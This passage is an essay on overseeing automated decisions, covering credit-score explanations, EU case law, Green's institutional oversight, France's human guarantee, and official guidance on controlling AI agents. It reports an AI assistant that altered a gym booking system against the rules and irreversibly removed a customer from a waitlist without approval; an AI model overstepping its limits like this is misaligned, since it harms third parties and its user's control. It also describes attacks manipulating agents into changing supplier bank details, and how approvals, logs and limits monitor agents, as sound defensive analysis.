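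The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note marking an apartment as unusual. The participants were lay people with little at stake, so loan officers might do better, but they might also do worse because they have many more files to read.

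Rudin's argument still holds in part. An auditor needs to predict what a model will do, and the simple, visible formula helped people do that. They had trouble when they had to use the formula while examining an individual case. A bank could therefore give auditors the whole model and show its loan officers mainly what is unusual about an application, such as wages that double from one month to the next. But someone has to anticipate what counts as unusual, and the false register entry in the cleaner's file would not be flagged.

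### What the EU court requires a company to explain

An explanation of one person's result can contain information that belongs to others. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out how to handle this under the General Data Protection Regulation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give a woman (CK in the judgment) a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. The score it sent her apparently indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

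An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. Such a list could reveal other people's data.

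The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because she could not follow it. The company still has to explain even when the process is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

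The words "actually applied" partly address Rudin's complaint that the regulation did not clearly require explanations to be accurate. A company that offered an approximation of its model might now have to show that the approximation is accurate for the person who asked. However, the ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank whose staff genuinely decide could be exempt from it.

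A company that believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as automatic grounds for refusing access need revision.

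This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy, without revealing its model to competitors. But CK then has to rely on someone else to check the explanation, and that person needs the expertise to do so. The procedure can also be very slow. The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the company owed her an explanation.

### Other people's data

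Whenever the rent office bases a refusal on someone else's income, explaining the refusal conflicts with that person's privacy. Telling the cleaner that a man at her address earns 1,900 euros a month reveals his earnings to a person who may hardly know him. But if the office writes only that her household income is too high, she cannot discover the mistake.

The office can avoid most of this conflict by disclosing only what she needs for her objection. She needs to know that the register places this man in her flat, because she can disprove that, but his exact income is irrelevant. The EU court similarly calls for giving access in ways that spare other people's rights wherever possible, but says that protecting those rights must not lead to withholding all information.

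Sometimes the two can't be separated. If the man did live with her and she doubted the amount, she would need the figure itself. An authority or court could then check it for her, or let her see it if she could not otherwise defend her claim.

### Copying the model

Trade secrets are harder to protect because an accurate explanation of a simple model also describes how it works. The bank's letter tells the cleaner, who has three years in her job and one missed payment, that an income of 27,000 euros would have been enough. For someone with three years and no missed payment the figure is 24,000, and for someone new to their job with no missed payment it is 30,000. A competitor who compares the three letters can work out that a missed payment raises the required income by 3,000 euros and that three years in a job lower it by 6,000. If each year counts equally, the competitor can reconstruct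 the whole scorecard.

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) worry that companies will keep using black boxes to stop competitors from copying their models, and propose explanations that are true but reveal as little as possible. In their example, a model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. The company tells a young applicant that it refused her because her income is below 5,000 and she is no older than 20. Both are true, and everyone who fits that description would be refused, but a competitor cannot tell that older people with the same income would be refused too. The method protected models effectively in tests against three copying strategies.

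The explanation protects the model but can mislead the applicant. She could reasonably conclude that she should reapply at 21, when the bank would refuse her again. She might also suspect age discrimination where there was none. Zhong and colleagues call the explanation faithful because the company could have split its rule into one for younger people and one for older people without changing any decision. A court seems unlikely to accept this as the principle "actually applied".

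Rudin's earlier paper traces the conflict to companies earning money from each prediction. Few customers would pay repeatedly for three rules about age and prior offences. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then publishing it. A public office could write this into its contracts, since it has no competitors. A private bank would have less reason to agree, so the EU court's solution, in which an authority sees more than the applicant does, looks more realistic for banks.

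### Gaming the system

Organisations also argue that people will manipulate a system once they know how it works. Rudin replies that if people can do this, the designers probably chose poor measures. Someone who improves her credit score should become more creditworthy in the process, as she does when she pays her bills on time. If a bank took off points for applying at midnight, she could get a better score by waiting until morning, without becoming any more likely to repay. The bank would then have good reason to drop the measure rather than hide it.

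Her reply works less well for detecting fraud. Suppose the rent office examines every claim in which the declared rent is more than 40% above the local average. That may be a sensible way to select claims, but if the office published the figure, a dishonest landlord and tenant could declare a rent 39% above the average. A better measure would not remove this problem entirely, because people could still stay just within any published threshold.

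The office can limit what it keeps secret, though. An honest applicant needs to know why the office doubts her claim and what evidence would resolve the doubt, and the office can tell her both once it has opened the check. It can withhold the exact threshold from the public but disclose it to the data protection authority, which can then test whether the rule unfairly singles out one group of tenants.

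## Oversight when nobody can check each decision

When an AI system makes more decisions than staff can check, an organisation can still control it by deciding whether to use it, testing it beforehand, limiting what it may do, and reviewing some of its results. Green calls this kind of control institutional oversight. He wants it to replace human review of single outputs as the main safeguard for government algorithms, because he finds that people mostly cannot do what such review requires.

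### Justification first, then public approval

Under his proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify the plan in a written report and get approval from the public or a body that answers to the public. The report must show that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can work with it.

Some uses can be ruled out at once because they cross a "red line", meaning that greater accuracy could not make them acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this group. After a false match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better reviewers might have prevented this arrest, but they would also have made it harder to argue against the police having the system.

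For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. "Trustworthy" here has nothing to do with whether staff trust it. The algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on this particular task, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code, training data and development. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests. The two considerations combine as follows:

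| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | people decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | the algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

At the rent office, software could add up twelve months of wages by itself, while officials would decide whether a nephew who stays four nights a week belongs to the household. One application can raise both questions, so the office would have to apply the table to each separately.

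If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green would start with quick online experiments on lay people, which can reveal problems and possible remedies, and then test the staff who will use the algorithm. The agency should go ahead only if these tests suggest that decisions improve and that people can perform the oversight expected of them. It would then keep monitoring, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before use.

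The rent office could run such a test without much staff time. Twenty caseworkers would each review 50 old files for which the office knows the correct outcome, and the software's recommendation would be wrong in ten of them. At three minutes per file, this would take 50 hours in total and show how often staff overturn wrong recommendations and how often they overturn right ones. The test would probably overstate how well caseworkers catch errors in their normal work, because they would know they were being tested and would see far more errors than usual.

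A short test also can't show what happens after months of use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments in which people relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and then had trouble detecting even obvious errors. The office should therefore repeat its test once staff are used to the software. According to Spatola, American states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are introducing inventories of government AI, impact assessments and human review, but an agency can do all of that without finding out whether its reviewers notice failures.

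Once the report is ready, the public must be able to read it and respond. Green suggests that cities copy a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance from Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department there must publish a report on the planned uses and effects, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the plan. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them. Courts often check whether the agency has done this. The procedure gives the public less power than the Cambridge model because the agency makes the final decision on its own proposal.

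### Delay, expertise and the person already wronged

Testing and approving software before use takes time, and the harm from the delay depends on how the office decides claims in the meantime. Suppose officials get 400 of 10,000 claims wrong each year and the new software would get 250 wrong. A nine-month approval process then leaves about 110 people with wrong decisions that the software would have avoided. But if the software would get 700 wrong, adopting it without a test adds 300 errors a year until someone notices. The office needs the test because it doesn't know beforehand which case it is in. The approval process also causes only one delay, whereas individual review slows down every decision.

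Model updates are a bigger problem. If the provider changes its model every few months and each version needs a public vote, the office will never run the current version. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers a sensible approach, although it addresses a company's internal reviews. Small changes, such as a reworded instruction, get a light review. A new model or more autonomy may need a full review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment. An agency could ask the public to approve the categories in advance and return to the council only for major changes.

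Agencies may also lack the expertise. A small town has no data scientists, and its councillors may accept what the vendor tells them. But the caseworker test needs old files and staff time more than technical knowledge, and one central body could test a product for many towns. An agency that cannot evaluate a system before buying it will hardly be able to supervise it afterwards, so the lack of expertise is as much a reason not to buy the system as an objection to the procedure. There is still a real danger that vendors will test their own products. It is also uncertain whether many citizens would take part, and Green concedes that robust public participation is an unsolved problem.

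The objection I find hardest to answer on the proposal's own terms concerns the person wronged today.

A report that the council approved last year does not correct the false entry in the cleaner's file. It may help her indirectly, since it records which error rate the office accepted and who signed for it, which would make it harder for the office's leaders to blame the caseworker. But the two stages include no appeal or compensation. Institutional oversight can replace a routine signature on every file, but the office would still need someone who can hear her case and reverse the refusal.

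### The French human guarantee

French medicine has a form of oversight called the "human guarantee", in which people review finished cases. *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, an interview with David Gruson, who originated the idea, describes two parts: patients learn that an algorithm processes their data as part of their care, and people intervene in how the AI works.

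Gruson promoted the idea through the Ethik-IA initiative, which had campaigned for it since 2017. France's national ethics committee recognised the principle in its opinions 129 and 130, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Vers une intelligence artificielle éthique et certifiée*, and the government included it in its bioethics bill. The bill became law in August 2021. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* explains that a health professional who decides to use a medical device with AI must inform the patient and must have access to the patient's data and the results.

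A doctor could fulfil these duties to inform without anyone checking whether the AI was right. That checking falls to "human guarantee colleges", which Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* describes as groups of suppliers, users and patients' representatives that review case files afterwards. In Baum and Laux's taxonomy, they are on the loop after operation. They can improve the system for later patients, but a doctor may already have treated the patients whose files they review.

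How much a college can detect depends on how many files it reads. Suppose a hospital's AI misreads 2% of scans, and the college reviews 100 randomly chosen files each quarter and raises an alarm if it finds four or more errors. If the error rate doubles to 4%, a quarterly review will miss the increase about 43% of the time. The college could read more files, or add some that are more likely to contain mistakes, such as those where the doctor and the AI disagreed. It should not read only those, because it would then miss cases where both made the same mistake.

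The World Health Organization took up the idea in its 2021 guidance on AI for health, under the name "human warranty". Patients and clinicians help evaluate a system during its development and use, and people supervise it at set points before and after the algorithm runs. This warranty is broader than the duties in the French law, but the guidance is not binding.

It is unclear how many hospitals review cases in this way. The Paris public hospital group AP-HP and Ethik-IA launched a compliance label in February 2023, which suggests that a workable procedure exists but not that it is common. *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a thesis based on interviews with seven AI designers and health professionals, concludes that the principle is necessary but insufficient, particularly on who is liable when something goes wrong.

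### What official guidance asks of AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Reviewing cases afterwards is less useful for agents, because they may already have done something irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a small example. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal.

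IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to continuously oversee all of an agent's work, and warns that constant approval requests lead them to approve without thinking. It therefore recommends combining limits, selected approvals, records and clear responsibility.

An organisation should first limit an agent to the tools and data it needs, and enforce those limits through the software's access controls, which work even when nobody is watching. An instruction such as "do not use the payment system" is weaker, because the agent may stop following it or an attacker may manipulate the agent into ignoring it.

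IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to be consulted about. Approval requests should be short and state the risk. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for both approvals and rejections, so that the extra work does not fall only on people who reject. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

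The Singaporean company Dayos, for example, scored each type of request to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

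IMDA recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, to check whether they still review its requests properly before approving them. A low override rate could mean either that the agent is very good or that the reviewer is careless. Response times are more informative, because a reviewer who approves a 40,000-euro payment in four seconds cannot have examined it.

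Organisations should also log what the agent does, in records that nobody can delete, and be able to trace each agent to someone responsible. The guidance could be stricter on tracing, because it allows an agent's identity to be linked to a person, a department or even a supervising agent. If it is linked to a department, the members can all blame one another after a loss. In one of the guidance's case studies, the accounting firm PwC does better by keeping the owner of each use accountable for it.

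Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain are more cautious. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their main concern is attackers. They also want human approval for high-stakes actions, separate agents for separate functions, and a ban on agents changing their own permissions. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added rules on agents to its technical standard for government AI.

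### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a hospital receives 4,000 invoices a month and wants an agent to process them. It could divide the work like this:

| Step | Human approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to the order and delivery record | no | staff can correct a wrong match before any money moves |
| Ask a supplier for missing details | only if the message departs from a fixed form | nobody can recall a sent message, and it might reveal confidential prices |
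| Add a supplier or change its bank details | yes, by two people | a false account number would divert every later payment |
| Pay a routine invoice of up to 2,000 euros | no, within fixed limits | the possible loss is small, and the records agree |
| Pay any other invoice | yes | the hospital may never recover the money |
| Reject an invoice, or hold it for more than ten days | yes | the supplier may depend on the money |
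| Change its own limits or the log | the agent has no access | otherwise none of the other controls would be reliable |

The most important approval is for a change to a supplier's bank details, well before any payment. If a fraudster persuades the agent to replace a supplier's account number, the person who later approves the payment sees a familiar name, a genuine order and the right amount, and few people would notice that the account number is wrong. When the details change, someone should telephone the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the message. Checking 30 changes a month at 15 minutes each takes seven and a half hours.

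The six agencies describe a similar attack, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the log looks normal because the actions appear to come from a trusted agent. The hospital can reduce this risk by using one agent to read invoices and another to prepare payments, so that a forged invoice never reaches an agent with the power to pay.

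Whether routine payments need approval is debatable. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need it, but also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. Checking all 4,000 invoices for three minutes each would take 200 hours a month. If 3,400 are routine, checking only the other 600 for ten minutes each would take 100 hours. Under a strict reading of the six agencies' advice, a person would have to release every payment. The hospital could comply by having someone approve the day's 170 routine payments with one click, but this would add very little scrutiny.

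Fixed limits protect the hospital better than that click. If routine payments average 400 euros, they total 68,000 euros on a normal working day. A daily ceiling of 80,000 euros would therefore rarely block them, and it would cap the loss from a sudden fault. The hospital also needs a monthly ceiling per supplier, because otherwise someone could split a false invoice for 15,000 euros into eight invoices of 1,875 euros and stay below the approval threshold.

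Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, already uses such a ceiling for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside those bounds. A ceiling on the total can't detect errors that cancel out, such as paying one employee 1,000 euros too much and another 1,000 too little. The hospital should therefore also check a random sample of routine payments each week.

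For every payment, the log should contain the invoice, the matching order, the rule that allowed the payment, the agent's version, and the name of anyone who approved it. The finance director, who sets the limits, should answer for losses from payments within those limits. A clerk should answer only for payments that she approved with enough time and information to judge them.

Rejected and delayed invoices are easy to overlook because guidance on irreversible actions focuses on money that leaves the hospital. If an agent keeps holding back a small cleaning firm's invoice over a mistyped order number, it makes no mistaken payment and exceeds no limit, but the firm may be unable to pay its staff. The hospital should therefore have a person look at the invoice after ten days and give the firm a telephone number to call before then.
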